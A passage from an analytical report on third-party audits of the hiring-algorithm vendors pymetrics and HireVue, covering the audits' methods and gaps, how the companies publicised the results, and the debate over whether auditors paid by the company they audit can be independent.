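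### Eight notebooks

The company's data scientists built each model in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines computer code with its results and written notes. They started from a standard template, and the main calculations sat in shared code that generally stayed the same from one client to the next. Wilson and colleagues received eight notebooks:

- the blank template;
- five completed notebooks that pymetrics had drawn at random from the previous six months' work;
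- one completed notebook from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test;
- one completed notebook together with the data behind it, which got most of the team's attention.

The vendor, not the auditors, drew the random sample. The auditors do not explain how the notebook that came with data was chosen, although most of their published numbers depend on that notebook.

The five randomly selected notebooks all used the standard code, which suggests that heavy customization was not the norm. But it could still have been fairly common, because the sample was small. If a quarter of all models had been heavily customized, a random sample of five would include none of them about 24% of the time.

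Eight notebooks also seem few for a company with more than 600 active client engagements between January and October 2020. The small number matters less for the shared code. If every model has to pass the same test, an auditor who confirms that the test works learns something about all of them. This approach can help when a vendor has too many models to audit one by one, but only if the staff actually run the test and the people in the bias group resemble the people who apply.

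### The five questions

Wilson and colleagues set out to answer five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule in the way pymetrics describes?
2. Do the models use race or gender as an input?
3. Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated data?
4. Does pymetrics have safeguards against human error and malice?
5. Does the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the test?

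Reading the code was enough to settle the questions about the rule and the inputs. The code correctly calculated the impact ratio for men and women, and for white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and multiracial players. It kept race and gender out of the training data and used them only to test the finished product.

The models still had indirect information about race and gender. In the data the team examined, between 30% and 47% of the traits differed significantly between men and women, depending on the statistical method. Between 18% and 33% of the comparisons between racial groups also showed a significant difference. A model could therefore favor one group because of how its members played, even without race or gender as inputs. The data scientist could remove traits obviously associated with a group before training, but the main protection was the test at the end.

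### An attempt to plant a biased model

To test whether a client could cheat, Wilson and colleagues imagined an employer that wanted pymetrics to approve a biased way of hiring. Clients choose the in group, so the auditors assumed this employer could supply any gameplay data it liked. It could submit data from white men only, for example, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as those of 50 people. The auditors considered this assumption unrealistically strong, since a real client would also have to deceive the pymetrics analyst who helped select the employees.

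The auditors then tried to produce a biased model with manipulated data, including synthetic in-groups with too many players of one kind, such as white men, but every attempt failed. Sometimes the software could not find a model that met the four-fifths rule, and stopped. In other cases it found a model that met the rule despite the skewed data. The auditors counted both outcomes as a success for pymetrics, though they did not publish the number of attempts or the resulting ratios.

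This result is only modest evidence, because the software calculates the impact ratio on the bias group, which the client does not supply. However badly the client skews the in group, the model still has to pass a test on other people's data, so the attack could work only if the code contained a way around the test. The team looked for one and found none, which is useful to know because the software screens millions of people. But the team did not try to skew the bias group. If that group is unrepresentative, a biased model can pass even when the software calculates the ratio correctly.

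### The checklist

A data scientist at pymetrics, unlike a client, could skip the bias test. They could train a model in the notebook and upload it, unchecked, to the system that scores applicants. That system did not repeat the test because, as Wilson and colleagues explain in the 2021 paper, pymetrics assumed its data scientists were trustworthy.

Pymetrics relied on manual review to catch mistakes. The data scientist who built a model filled in a checklist of more than 100 questions about it, copying in figures such as each group's pass rate and explaining any significant departure from the template. A second data scientist then reviewed the notebook and the checklist before the model went into use. Two people would have had to collude to release a biased model on purpose, and a careless mistake would have had to get past both.

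Wilson and colleagues judged that this offered "a reasonable level of assurance". They also thought a technical barrier would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build. That seems too pessimistic. The scoring system could have run each new model on a stored bias group and refused any with a ratio below 0.8. A determined insider might have gotten around this check, but it would have stopped anyone who forgot the test.

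The audit's evidence about the code is much stronger than its evidence about the people who used it. The auditors describe the checklist's design in detail, but they do not mention comparing completed checklists with the models pymetrics released. Apart from the one demonstration they watched, their confidence in the staff therefore rests on a written procedure, much as ORCAA's confidence in HireVue did.

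### The study of missing data

Some players skip a game or lose their internet connection partway through, which leaves gaps in their data. The company filled each gap with the median value for that trait. Wilson and colleagues worried that this could affect groups differently. In the data they had, Black players were missing more traits than players of other races, and since the groups also played differently, the overall median might misrepresent them. Giving many people the same value can make groups look more alike than they are, so a model might pass the bias test when it would have failed with complete data.

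The team first compared the median with other ways of filling in missing values. It took the bias group from the one client for which it had data and removed every player with a missing trait, which cut the group from 10,786 players to 8,120. It then deleted between 10% and 50% of the values at random and filled them in again using the median and six methods that estimate a missing value from the player's other traits or from similar players. When the team checked the results against the true values, the median did worst and a decision tree, which predicts a value through a series of yes-or-no splits, did best.

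To compare the methods for filling in gaps, the team deleted values at random, but the real gaps were not random. They were more common among Black players, and in the two games that the auditors use as illustrations, most players with any gap were missing most or all of that game's traits. Filling in a whole missing game is harder than filling in a single value. The methods might therefore rank differently for the players with real gaps, whom the team had removed from the comparison.

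The next test matters more for the company's claim. The auditors recalculated the impact ratio of the model pymetrics had chosen for this client, using each of the seven methods in turn to fill in the bias group's missing data. The ratio stayed at or above 0.8 with every method for pass marks up to the 80th percentile. So although the median was a poor way to reconstruct missing data, it had not made a failing model look like a passing one. The auditors do not report the same result for a pass mark at the 90th percentile, and an impact ratio often falls as the pass mark rises. An employer that considered only the top 10% would have been outside the range that pymetrics tested.

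Finally, the team trained new models on data filled in by each method. The decision-tree model had the highest impact ratio at the 80th percentile, and the auditors called it the "fairest" overall, but it identified 68% of the client's top performers, compared with 75% for the original model. The extra-trees model had about the same impact ratio as the original and identified 77% of top performers. The auditors thought extra trees might be the best choice but wanted tests on other clients' data before recommending it.

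In the 2021 paper, Wilson and colleagues write that they could not find an alternative model that outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance, and they omit the results for brevity. This is hard to reconcile with the report, in which the auditors found a fairer model that was somewhat worse at recognizing top performers. Perhaps they considered the differences too small to count, or meant that no alternative was clearly better overall. According to a note in the paper, the co-authors from pymetrics did not alter the audit's methods or results. But readers of the paper alone would not learn about the fairer model, and an employer might want to decide for itself whether to accept the trade-off.

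### Who was in the bias group

The audit's most important gap is that it did not establish whether the bias group, the people on whom pymetrics tested its models, resembled real applicants. Wilson and colleagues say they were unable to audit this. The work plan had called for Wilson to query the company's database and verify a random draw from it, but the auditors do not describe doing this. Even a truly random draw would not have shown that the group resembled applicants, because the database might have been unrepresentative.

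One possible cause was that only people who answered an optional survey on race and gender could enter the bias group. The company reported a response rate of over 75%. It also gave the auditors its own study of about 40,000 applicants to four clients, which found no real relationship between people's race or gender and their willingness to answer. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring, though the evidence came from the company itself and remains confidential.

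The other possible cause was that the bias group came from people who had applied to earlier clients. They lived in 191 countries, with about 40% in the United States, and the company had built models for 16 of the 23 major occupation categories in a standard US classification. The company matched the bias group to a new client's applicants by language and device but, according to the 2021 paper, only "occasionally" by region. The diversity of this population doesn't make it a good match for the people who apply to, say, a bank in Chicago. The ratio could be 0.9 for the whole population but 0.7 for the bank's applicants.

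Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, later examined the real applicants. The company gave them its models' recommendations on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The terms were similar to Northeastern's and included the same right to have fixes recorded beside negative findings. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But each employer fills particular positions, and a favorable ratio in one position does not help an applicant who loses out in another.

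When the researchers looked at each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed practically and statistically significant adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, which suggests that the combinations of race and gender the auditors had agreed to leave out were important.

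These findings do not contradict the audit, which never looked at real applicants. Some of the positions may have used customized models, or models older than the code the auditors read. Other failures could be due to chance. The significance test checks only for a gap of any size, so a position with a true ratio of 0.82 could record 0.78 and count as a failure. But we would also expect these results if the bias group often differed from the actual applicants. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

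Wilson and colleagues had argued that an unrepresentative bias group was only a limited concern, because pymetrics tested its models again on real applicants and withdrew any that failed. The company's written procedure called for testing each position and location separately. But the auditors had left this re-testing out of their scope, so they were relying on an unverified safeguard to make up for a possible weakness in the bias group that they could not check. In the report they state as fact that pymetrics re-tests its models, but in the 2021 paper they write only that it "claims to". The 2026 study does not report whether pymetrics withdrew the models that failed, so it remains unclear how well the safeguard worked.

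### A qualified pass

Wilson and colleagues, the auditors, wrote that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit, subject to the qualifications and limitations" set out earlier in their report. They confirmed that the source code carried out the bias test as pymetrics described it. They also said that the process produces models that conform to the four-fifths rule for gender and for race.

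The statement about the code is well supported, because the auditors read the code, tried to get around it and watched a data scientist use it. The statement about the models is too broad, because the evidence shows only that they conformed when pymetrics tested them on its bias group. An employer that bought a standard model in the summer of 2020 could reasonably believe that the software had calculated an impact ratio for each of the seven groups, and that each ratio was at least 0.8 among past players. To learn the ratios among its own applicants, the employer would have had to calculate them from the applicants' results.

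## How the two vendors publicized their audits

HireVue released ORCAA's report on January 12, 2021, more than seven months after ORCAA did the audit. In its press release, HireVue (2021) announced the results together with its decision to stop analyzing applicants' faces. Zuloaga (2021) gave a longer account the same day in *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's blog.

### HireVue's press release and ORCAA's report

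In the release, HireVue gave the audit's result in one quotation: "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." ORCAA had written "The assessments", and its report's title and first paragraph limited the audit to pre-built assessments. The change made a finding about one use of one product line sound like a finding about everything HireVue sells, although adding the company's name is ordinary editing, since readers of the release would not know which assessments ORCAA meant. Zuloaga added "HireVue" inside the quotation marks without brackets, but she also included the rest of the sentence, in which ORCAA reported finding no operational risks for clients.

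HireVue said in its release that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates. It called this "a representative use case", whereas ORCAA had called it "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, and HireVue, which knows its own customers, may have had good reasons to think the case was typical. But readers would probably assume that ORCAA thought so too, which ORCAA had taken care not to say. Parker himself weakened the claim three weeks later, when he told SHRM that HireVue had thousands of customized models at different companies and that they were not interchangeable.

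The release also left out most of what would have helped an employer judge the result. HireVue did not mention that ORCAA had excluded custom assessments, or that it had taken HireVue's word on which fixes were complete. It also omitted the unfinished work on accents and the finding that human review was unevenly distributed across ethnic groups. Zuloaga wrote only that the audit had produced "focus areas" for improvement and some research questions.

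Zuloaga also quoted ORCAA as saying that fairness work is a continual process of improvement, not a checklist from regulators. ORCAA had said this only of "much" fairness work, just after noting that clear legal standards such as the four-fifths rule are easier to audit. Without those qualifications, the remark reads as an argument against checklists in general.

HireVue also announced that it and ORCAA would "continue to collaborate" on improving its products. ORCAA's report does not mention this. Further work with ORCAA might well have made the products fairer, but anyone judging ORCAA's independence would want to know whether it expected more paid work when it wrote the report. HireVue did not say when they had agreed to continue or on what terms.

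### The end of facial analysis

HireVue stopped building visual analysis into new models in early 2020, before ORCAA began its audit. It gave roughly that date in the release and did not credit the audit, saying it had made the change "independently". But because it announced the change and the audit together, about ten months after the change, some people thought the decision was new. EPIC wrote that HireVue had announced it would stop relying on facial analysis, and Wired reported that the company was killing the feature off. Zuloaga may have added to the confusion by dating the decision to "earlier this year" in a post that went up on January 12, presumably because she had drafted it in 2020.

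HireVue wrote that it had removed visual analysis from "all of its new assessments", which was accurate but left out the existing ones. According to ORCAA's report, dated four weeks earlier, some existing models still used visual features, and HireVue was removing those features at each model's annual review. HireVue's algorithms could still have been scoring some applicants' faces on the day of the announcement.

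The two documents also give different reasons for the change. In its release, HireVue credited better language analysis. ORCAA recorded stakeholders' worries that visual analysis might make candidates uncomfortable and would send people with head or face coverings to human review more often. Nobody knew whether that review would help or hurt them.

Both explanations can be true. Parker came closest to combining them when he told VentureBeat that the decision followed negative news coverage and an internal assessment that the benefit did not justify the concern. In the release, HireVue said it had acted "proactively" and did not mention the coverage or EPIC's complaint. It also took credit for setting up an expert advisory board in 2019. Alex Engler of Brookings pointed out that the board's expert on AI fairness, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had quit that same year over HireVue's resistance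 to dropping video analysis.

### Access to the report

ORCAA left distribution of the audit report to its client, HireVue. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), a short notice on ORCAA's website, linked to Wired's story and sent readers to HireVue for the report.

VentureBeat found that HireVue required people to sign a legal agreement before they could read the eight-page report. Engler wrote that he had to agree not to share the document and so would not quote from it. VentureBeat does not describe the agreement's terms, so the ban on sharing rests on Engler's word. He had no obvious reason to invent it, since it made his own case harder to support. HireVue could quote the report selectively in a press release, but Engler, who accused it of doing so, did not feel free to print the passages it had left out.

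HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent because it had made the report publicly available. Anyone who accepted the terms could read the report, which made HireVue more open than most companies that commission audits. The terms seem to have lapsed since then. In April 2022 HR Brew described HireVue's full audit reports as available for download, without mentioning any conditions, and a copy of ORCAA's report on HireVue's website now opens directly. But journalists wrote most of their stories in the first few weeks.

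### The charge of misrepresentation

In a January 2021 Fast Company article, *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable*, Engler accused HireVue of using a partial quotation and misleading phrasing to suggest that ORCAA had verified that HireVue's many assessments were free of bias. He argued that the report did not support this conclusion, because the audit covered one use case and did not examine the assessments that critics had objected to, such as those that analyzed faces or predicted job performance.

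The wording of the release mostly supports him, as does some of the coverage. Wired reported that, according to HireVue, the audit showed its software was not biased. ORCAA had not said that, and could not have while the effect of accents was still under study.

Engler overstated his case in two places. ORCAA did discuss facial analysis with stakeholders and recorded their concerns, though it described no tests of its own. Engler also wrote that the report makes clear that ORCAA had proposed more holistic examinations of HireVue's algorithms, but the report contains no such proposal, unless he meant the follow-up studies HireVue had planned. Zuloaga told The Markup nearly the opposite, that HireVue would have accepted an audit of its whole process and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. Appel's public defense of the narrow scope fits her account better than Engler's.

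HireVue did not answer Engler before his article appeared. Parker then told VentureBeat that he disputed the charge and was proud of the audit's outcome. The company was more specific with The Markup, saying the release had specified that the audit covered only one scenario. This was true but a weak defense, because HireVue had also called the scenario representative, which invited readers to generalize from it.

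O'Neil, who was in the best position to say whether HireVue had described her work fairly, declined to comment for Engler's article and told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. She did not say why, but confidentiality agreements are common in this business. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of Arthur, a company that monitors AI systems for bias, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into "marketing collateral" and was undermining the legitimacy of the whole field. Appel, speaking to VentureBeat, did not blame his client. He linked complaints about how HireVue had released the results to the lack of legal standards, and suggested that the law should make companies disclose audit reports as they disclose financial statements.

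Good publicity was also of some use to ORCAA, which reposted on its website a passage in which Kahn called the audit an example for other businesses to follow. The repost has an ellipsis in place of Kahn's sentence saying that "PR damage control might have been part of the motivation". That sentence also called HireVue a pioneer, so ORCAA may just have been shortening the passage.

### The Landers review

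In January Zuloaga had written that HireVue was planning additional audits "to affirm the efficacy of our solutions". That wording presumes a favorable result, which HireVue probably already knew, because the next report it released was three months old by the time it came out. On April 7, 2021, HireVue (2021) announced the findings under the title *Independent audit affirms the scientific foundation of Hirevue assessments*. The auditor was Richard Landers, an industrial-organizational psychologist whose firm HireVue had hired to examine the validity questions that ORCAA had mostly not addressed.

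Landers's verdict was favorable, and HireVue accurately quoted its main sentence, which said that the company generally "reaches or exceeds industry standards" and that the audit had exposed no weakness that critically undermined its approach. HireVue also quoted Landers as saying that its way of analyzing jobs results in "trustworthy content-related validation evidence and subsequent hiring decisions". In HireVue's *IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (2020), however, Landers calls the evidence trustworthy but not the hiring decisions. HireVue may have taken the quotation from a draft or a fuller version, but as printed it implies that Landers vouched for decisions that employers make and that he had not examined.

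HireVue also wrote that Landers had spent "considerable time" interviewing its scientists and had reviewed close to 1,000 pages (the exact count was 983). But Landers reports that he spent 18 hours on meetings and reading before he began to write, including nine on reading. Covering every page in those nine hours would have left about 33 seconds for each, though he read some of the material later, while drafting. HireVue then corrected factual errors in his draft, and he made the final revisions using his own judgment.

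ORCAA had reported that the video models accurately predict trained evaluators' ratings, but that accuracy matters less if the evaluators disagree with one another. Landers found that agreement among HireVue's evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, depending on the competency, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. He thought this a bit low compared with published research on structured interviews, which reports reliability of about 0.84, but he warned that the two figures might not be comparable.

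Landers reviewed HireVue's own tables and saw no significant adverse impact. HireVue had calculated the pass rates in those tables with the pass mark at the 34th percentile, so about two-thirds of people would pass. An impact ratio usually looks better at such a lenient mark than at a strict one. Landers sensibly recommended that HireVue study adverse impact separately among each customer's applicants, but the press release does not include this recommendation.

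Landers found support for HireVue's games that measure cognitive ability, but the company had no data on whether its emotional intelligence games gave consistent scores. It had never compared one of these, meant to measure impulse control, with an established test of that trait. Landers also thought a personality scale labelled "emotional stability" might actually measure extraversion.

None of this contradicts his overall verdict, since many commercial tests have similar gaps. But an employer about to buy the emotional intelligence games would have wanted to know about these gaps. HireVue did say in the release that the audit had helped it identify improvements. Its example was combining interviews, conversational AI and chatbots into "an elegant assessment", which Landers does not recommend anywhere in the executive summary.

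### The DCI audit

HireVue announced its next bias audit in a January 2023 press release, before there were any results. DCI Consulting Group, which advises employers on complying with discrimination law, had just begun work (HireVue, 2023). DCI was to examine video and game algorithms for bias by race, gender and combinations of the two, across several job levels and use cases, following New York City's proposed rules for its new law on hiring algorithms.

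This scope was much broader than ORCAA's single use case. HireVue also promised in advance to put the results on its website, which makes a bad result harder to hide. Even so, the headline of its release began "Hirevue leads industry in fair and ethical hiring practice", although the auditor had not yet found anything. HireVue also listed its earlier audits as part of the evidence of its commitment to fairness. It said that they had covered its algorithms and its scientific and consulting practices, but did not mention that ORCAA had looked at only one use case.

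### How pymetrics and Harver described their audits

Pymetrics could not put conditions on reading its audit, because Wilson had posted the report on his own page, *Algorithm Audits*. Wilson was also free to talk about the audit. He told HR Brew that pymetrics had passed overall, but stressed that he had not tested whether its games pick people who would be good at the job, which was more direct than anything HireVue's customers heard from O'Neil.

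HR Brew directed its readers to the peer-reviewed results on the pymetrics website. An employer that read only those results would have missed the fairer alternative model described in the auditors' full report.

Polli also cited the audit when she praised New York City's law. According to Axios's *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, she noted that pymetrics had hired a team from Northeastern University to make sure its tests did not produce a disparate impact by race or gender. This description discloses that pymetrics paid for the audit but overstates what the audit covered. Wilson and colleagues had confirmed that the software checked for adverse impact among past players, but they had not looked at the outcomes of real applicants. The wording is Axios's, so the overstatement may not be Polli's. She had a commercial interest in the law, since a requirement for audits favors a vendor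 that already has one. In an interview with Fortune (2019) the year before the audit, she had described the four-fifths rule as only a "minimum standard for avoiding bias".

By June 2023 pymetrics belonged to Harver, another seller of hiring software, and a commercial firm, BABL AI, had taken over the auditing. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), addressed to "pymetrics inc. (Harver)", the lead auditor writes that BABL AI has "independently audited the bias testing assertions" of the company and the documents behind them. This wording means that BABL AI checked the company's claims about its own testing, which is less than many people would understand by an independently audited algorithm.

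Harver was less careful in the public summary that accompanies BABL AI's July 2025 audit. It wrote that the findings showed compliance with the audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". Compliance cannot ensure that, because New York's law requires an audit and the publication of impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio. A company could comply with the law and publish very low impact ratios.

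In May, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers who had studied pymetrics' real applicants had found "clear racial disparities". Their data end in 2022, so the study does not test what Harver wrote in 2025. It does show that a vendor can get bad publicity for being open, since pymetrics had shared the data that let the researchers calculate these disparities. A vendor that shares only documents runs less risk of this.

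### The deaf applicant's complaint

In March 2025, the ACLU of Colorado filed a complaint about a deaf woman who says she was not given the human captioning she requested when she sought a promotion at Intuit. HireVue's auditors had little evidence about deaf applicants. The complaint is an allegation, and one applicant's experience cannot show how HireVue's software treats deaf people in general.

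It also does not refute ORCAA's findings, because ORCAA audited assessments for early-career hires, not for promotions. ORCAA had written that HireVue usually lacked data on disability, but HireVue left that limitation out of its publicity. An employer that relied on the press release could have assumed that the audit covered deaf applicants.

If the allegation is true, HireVue's plan to encourage candidates to ask about accommodations would not have helped this applicant, who did ask. HireVue's help pages describe an alternative that some employers offer, in which candidates watch the questions and answer in sign language. The algorithm does not score these interviews, which avoids the risk of scoring a deaf person's answers badly. But an audit of scores would then leave out the people who choose this option, and someone would have to check separately whether they get a fair chance.

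The complaint bears more directly on Landers's review. He noted that HireVue provides accommodations when candidates request them, which he called standard practice. He added that this lets HireVue avoid claiming that its assessments are valid for people with disabilities. He relied on what the company told him and does not describe checking any requests. The complaint describes a request that, by the applicant's account, did not lead to an accommodation.

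## The dispute over whether paid auditors are independent

HireVue and pymetrics both advertised independent audits, although each had chosen its auditor and paid for the work. The Northeastern University team that audited pymetrics expected objections and defended the arrangement in its report. Some people still objected, and the most detailed criticism came from other researchers in the team's field.

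### The auditors' case for payment

Wilson and colleagues conceded that taking money from pymetrics raised "legitimate concerns" about their objectivity. They took it because they thought a norm of unpaid audits would be worse. If people trusted only unpaid audits, auditors would need another source of income, which would exclude many academics and investigative journalists. Graduate students also did part of the work, and the auditors argued that expecting them to do it unpaid would worsen the existing imbalance of power between students and professors.

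After consulting other academics, the team tried to use the contract to keep the payment from influencing the findings. For example, the fee did not depend on the result.

These are good reasons to pay auditors, but they don't show that the audited company should be the one paying. Wilson and colleagues mention governments, foundations and endowments as neutral sources of funding, and their case for taking pymetrics' money depends largely on such funding being unavailable.

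The auditors also had an interest that did not depend on how, or whether, they were paid. In the 2021 conference paper, Wilson and colleagues say they hope their example will encourage more companies to let auditors in, and a scathing report might have deterred those companies. Nothing suggests that this interest affected their findings.

### Engler's comparison

Writing for Brookings, Alex Engler judged the pymetrics audit substantially deeper and more transparent than HireVue's. He thought HireVue's might not count as an audit under clear professional standards, only as a "case study or review". He considered it relevant that the academics who audited pymetrics had other sources of income, while ORCAA, which audited HireVue, depended directly on its clients.

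Engler's larger argument is about which auditors stay in business. Even an auditing firm with high standards has to sell its services, and he expects this to decide which firms survive. If clients prefer lenient auditors, the market could become more lenient even if no auditor lowered its standards.

Accounting firms face the same temptation, but they have more to lose. Engler cites Ernst & Young, whose reputation suffered after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard. A company rarely collapses because its hiring algorithm discriminates, and applicants seldom have the data to prove that it does. An auditor that misses discrimination is therefore unlikely to be found out, and Engler adds that it would not share the client's legal liability unless a contract required it.

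This is plausible, but two audits are very weak evidence for it. Even if funding made no difference, the academics' audit would have been the deeper one about half the time. The audits also differed in many other ways. Wilson's team specialized in testing software, and ORCAA's method centered on interviews. Pymetrics had a precise, documented claim that an auditor could check against its code, while HireVue had a complaint pending at the FTC. Perhaps pymetrics chose auditors who would read its code because it was confident about what they would find. Engler himself attributes part of the gap to the lack of standards, which left each auditor free to decide what an audit was.

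In a third case, the commercial firm BABL AI later took over the auditing of pymetrics. It checked the company's claims about its own testing, which is a shallower audit than Northeastern's. Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment* describes this as an annual audit, so BABL AI could lose the renewal, as Engler's theory would require. But by then New York City's law determined much of the audit's required content, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money either.

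Engler also proposed criteria for an independent audit. The auditor should control publication, keep its methods from the company, receive payment before delivering results and have no other financial relationship with the client. The pymetrics audit meets most of these, but Engler also wants auditors not to assume that the company is acting in good faith, and Wilson's team did assume this. His criteria don't address whether auditors may write a paper with the company afterward, as these auditors did.

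### The paper with four pymetrics authors

The paper appeared in March 2021 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading academic conference on the harms of algorithms. Engler mentioned its acceptance there as one of the audit's merits. At the same conference a year later, *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) used the audit paper as its main example of research with a conflict of interest.

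Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, which had paid for the audit and limited its scope. The company's chief executive, Frida Polli, was listed last, a position that computer scientists often reserve for the senior or supervising author. Wilson was on the conference's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Young and colleagues do not allege that he influenced the decision, and the reviewers were not supposed to know who wrote the paper.

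Young and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors disclosed the relationship, but argue that this did not make the research independent. They cite a committee of the US National Academies, which warned that people can disclose a conflict of interest without managing it. They also disclose their own social relationship with the founder of Parity, which they describe as a competitor of pymetrics.

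The objection to the co-authorship is strong. According to *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson's web page, the audit team alone wrote the final report. According to a note in the paper, pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion, but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. Readers cannot tell who wrote which sentences of the paper. An auditor who publishes with the audited company also comes to share its interest in how people receive the work.

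Two other points from Young and colleagues are weaker. The first is that Pymetrics defined the scope of the audit. The company did get the auditors to accept its standard of fairness and its choice of groups, but the contract let Wilson decide how to do the work, and the work plan did not include the study of missing data. The second is their suspicion that the reviewers did not know about the funding, because the conference did not yet require authors to disclose it.

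The reviewers probably knew that pymetrics had paid for the audit. The published paper still has "Major University" twice where Northeastern's name belongs, apparently left over from the anonymous version sent for review, and one of these is in the passage explaining the payment. The reviewers may still not have realized that half the authors were pymetrics employees. The only funding listed in the published paper's acknowledgments is a National Science Foundation grant.

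### Whether a bad result would have come out

Young and colleagues also think it unlikely that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims. They are almost certainly right about this paper. The contract called only for a report, which pymetrics planned to distribute to its clients. Wilson and colleagues say that after the audit, when both sides knew the result, they and the company agreed to write the paper. Polli would have been very unlikely to put her name to a paper reporting that her product had failed.

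But a bad result could have become public, because the contract allowed Northeastern University, after a short review, to publish whatever the team found. The four academics could have submitted a paper of their own, but they had no obligation to do so, and a team that hoped to attract more companies might have been content to post a report online.

It would also have been awkward for pymetrics if no report had appeared. Young and colleagues cite a company blog post, *Third-Party Auditing: Why We Invited External Experts into Our Codebase*, as evidence that pymetrics used the paper's acceptance in its marketing. But they date the post May 13, 2020, ten months before the conference, so it can't be evidence of that unless the company updated it later. If the date is right, though, pymetrics had announced the audit before anyone knew the outcome, and customers could have asked what happened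 to it.

The contract could do nothing about self-selection, in which only companies that expect to pass commission an audit at all. This can produce the same public record as suppression. Suppose there are 100 vendors, of which 60 would pass an honest audit and 40 would fail:

- **Suppression:** All 100 commission audits. The 60 that pass publish the results, while 36 of the 40 that fail hide them. The public sees 60 passes and four failures.
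- **Self-selection:** Every auditor publishes every result, but vendors have a good idea of how they would do. Only 30 of the good vendors and two of the bad ones commission audits. The public sees 30 passes and two failures.

In both cases about 94% of published audits are passes, although only 60% of vendors deserve to pass. A right to publish would fix the first problem but not the second. It might make self-selection worse, because a vendor that can't hide a failed audit has more reason to avoid being audited.

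Self-selection does little harm to an employer buying from an audited vendor, since that vendor did pass. But it would be a mistake to infer from the published audits that hiring algorithms in general are fair. In the second example, 38 of the 68 vendors without an audit would have failed one.

Some evidence suggests that pymetrics self-selected into being audited. It had already published some of its code for bias testing, and Wilson and colleagues attribute the audit's success largely to the company having adopted and documented practices that outsiders could evaluate. Cathy O'Neil similarly considered the algorithms of ORCAA's clients better thought out than most.

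Young and colleagues draw on medical reviews covering several decades, which found that company-sponsored studies tend to favor the sponsor. In two studies of professional meetings, every industry-sponsored contribution favored the sponsor. This pattern could also come from suppression or self-selection, since a drug company may withhold unfavorable trials or pay mainly for trials it expects to go well. But the reviews also found that even when a sponsored study's methods were sound, its researchers could interpret the results in the sponsor's favor. That problem could affect even an audit published in full.

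### One audit in two texts

The pymetrics auditors described the same work twice, once on their own and once with the company, which gives an unusual chance to look for favorable interpretation. The two accounts differ most clearly on whether any of the alternative models the auditors trained was better than the company's own.

Other passages changed too:

| Subject | Auditors' report | Paper with pymetrics co-authors |
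|---|---|---|
| Alternative models | One was fairer but recognized fewer top performers; another recognized slightly more | None outperformed the original |
| Purpose of the product | To filter out applicants before the interview stage | To find the applicants with the greatest potential and pass them on to interviews |
| Missing data | Black players tended to have more of it | The amount differed among groups |
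| Drawback of relying on the four-fifths rule | It may put legal compliance above the values of others, such as job seekers | It may put legal compliance above other concepts of fairness |
| Data privacy | The auditors did not examine it | The auditors did not examine it, but pymetrics follows an international security standard |

All five changes make pymetrics look better, or at least spare it some embarrassment. The last is odd because it puts an assurance about the company in a list of things the auditors had not checked.

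The statement about alternative models is the most important, and it may have an innocent explanation. The models differed mainly in recall, the share of the client's top performers they recognized. Compared with the original model, recall was seven percentage points lower for the model the auditors had called "fairest" and two points higher for the extra-trees model. On the other three performance measures, these models were within 0.01 of one another.

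Clients typically supplied data on 50 to 100 top performers. If this client did too, the fairest model missed about four to seven people whom the original recognized, and the extra-trees model recognized one or two more than the original. The auditors had also judged which model was fairest by a stricter pass mark than pymetrics normally used, so they could reasonably have decided that none of the alternatives was clearly better. Even so, the paper could have mentioned the trade-off in one more sentence.

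The joint text was more favorable to pymetrics on this point, but the comparison does not show that pymetrics caused the change. Only the drafts could show who made each change. The auditors may have reconsidered their judgment, or lost the qualification while cutting a 23-page report to a 12-page paper. The authors say pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion, where the changes about the product's purpose, the four-fifths rule and privacy appear. The passages on missing data and alternative models are in the results, which they say the company did not materially alter.

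Not every change helped pymetrics. In the paper, the authors disclose that the scoring system did not repeat the bias test, and they are more cautious about whether pymetrics re-tests its models. So it would be wrong to say that the company's co-authors turned a critical report into an advertisement. A safer conclusion is that readers should prefer the text the auditors wrote alone, which is available here because Wilson posted it.

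### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors report differently when the audited company chooses and pays them. It provides much better evidence than arguments about two hiring audits, which can't settle the question. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for some factories but not others.

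Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The system had safeguards that many people would recommend for algorithm audits. The regulator certified the auditors and could disqualify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

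The audit system still worked badly. Factories that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. The researchers concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a treatment group, for which they changed four things:

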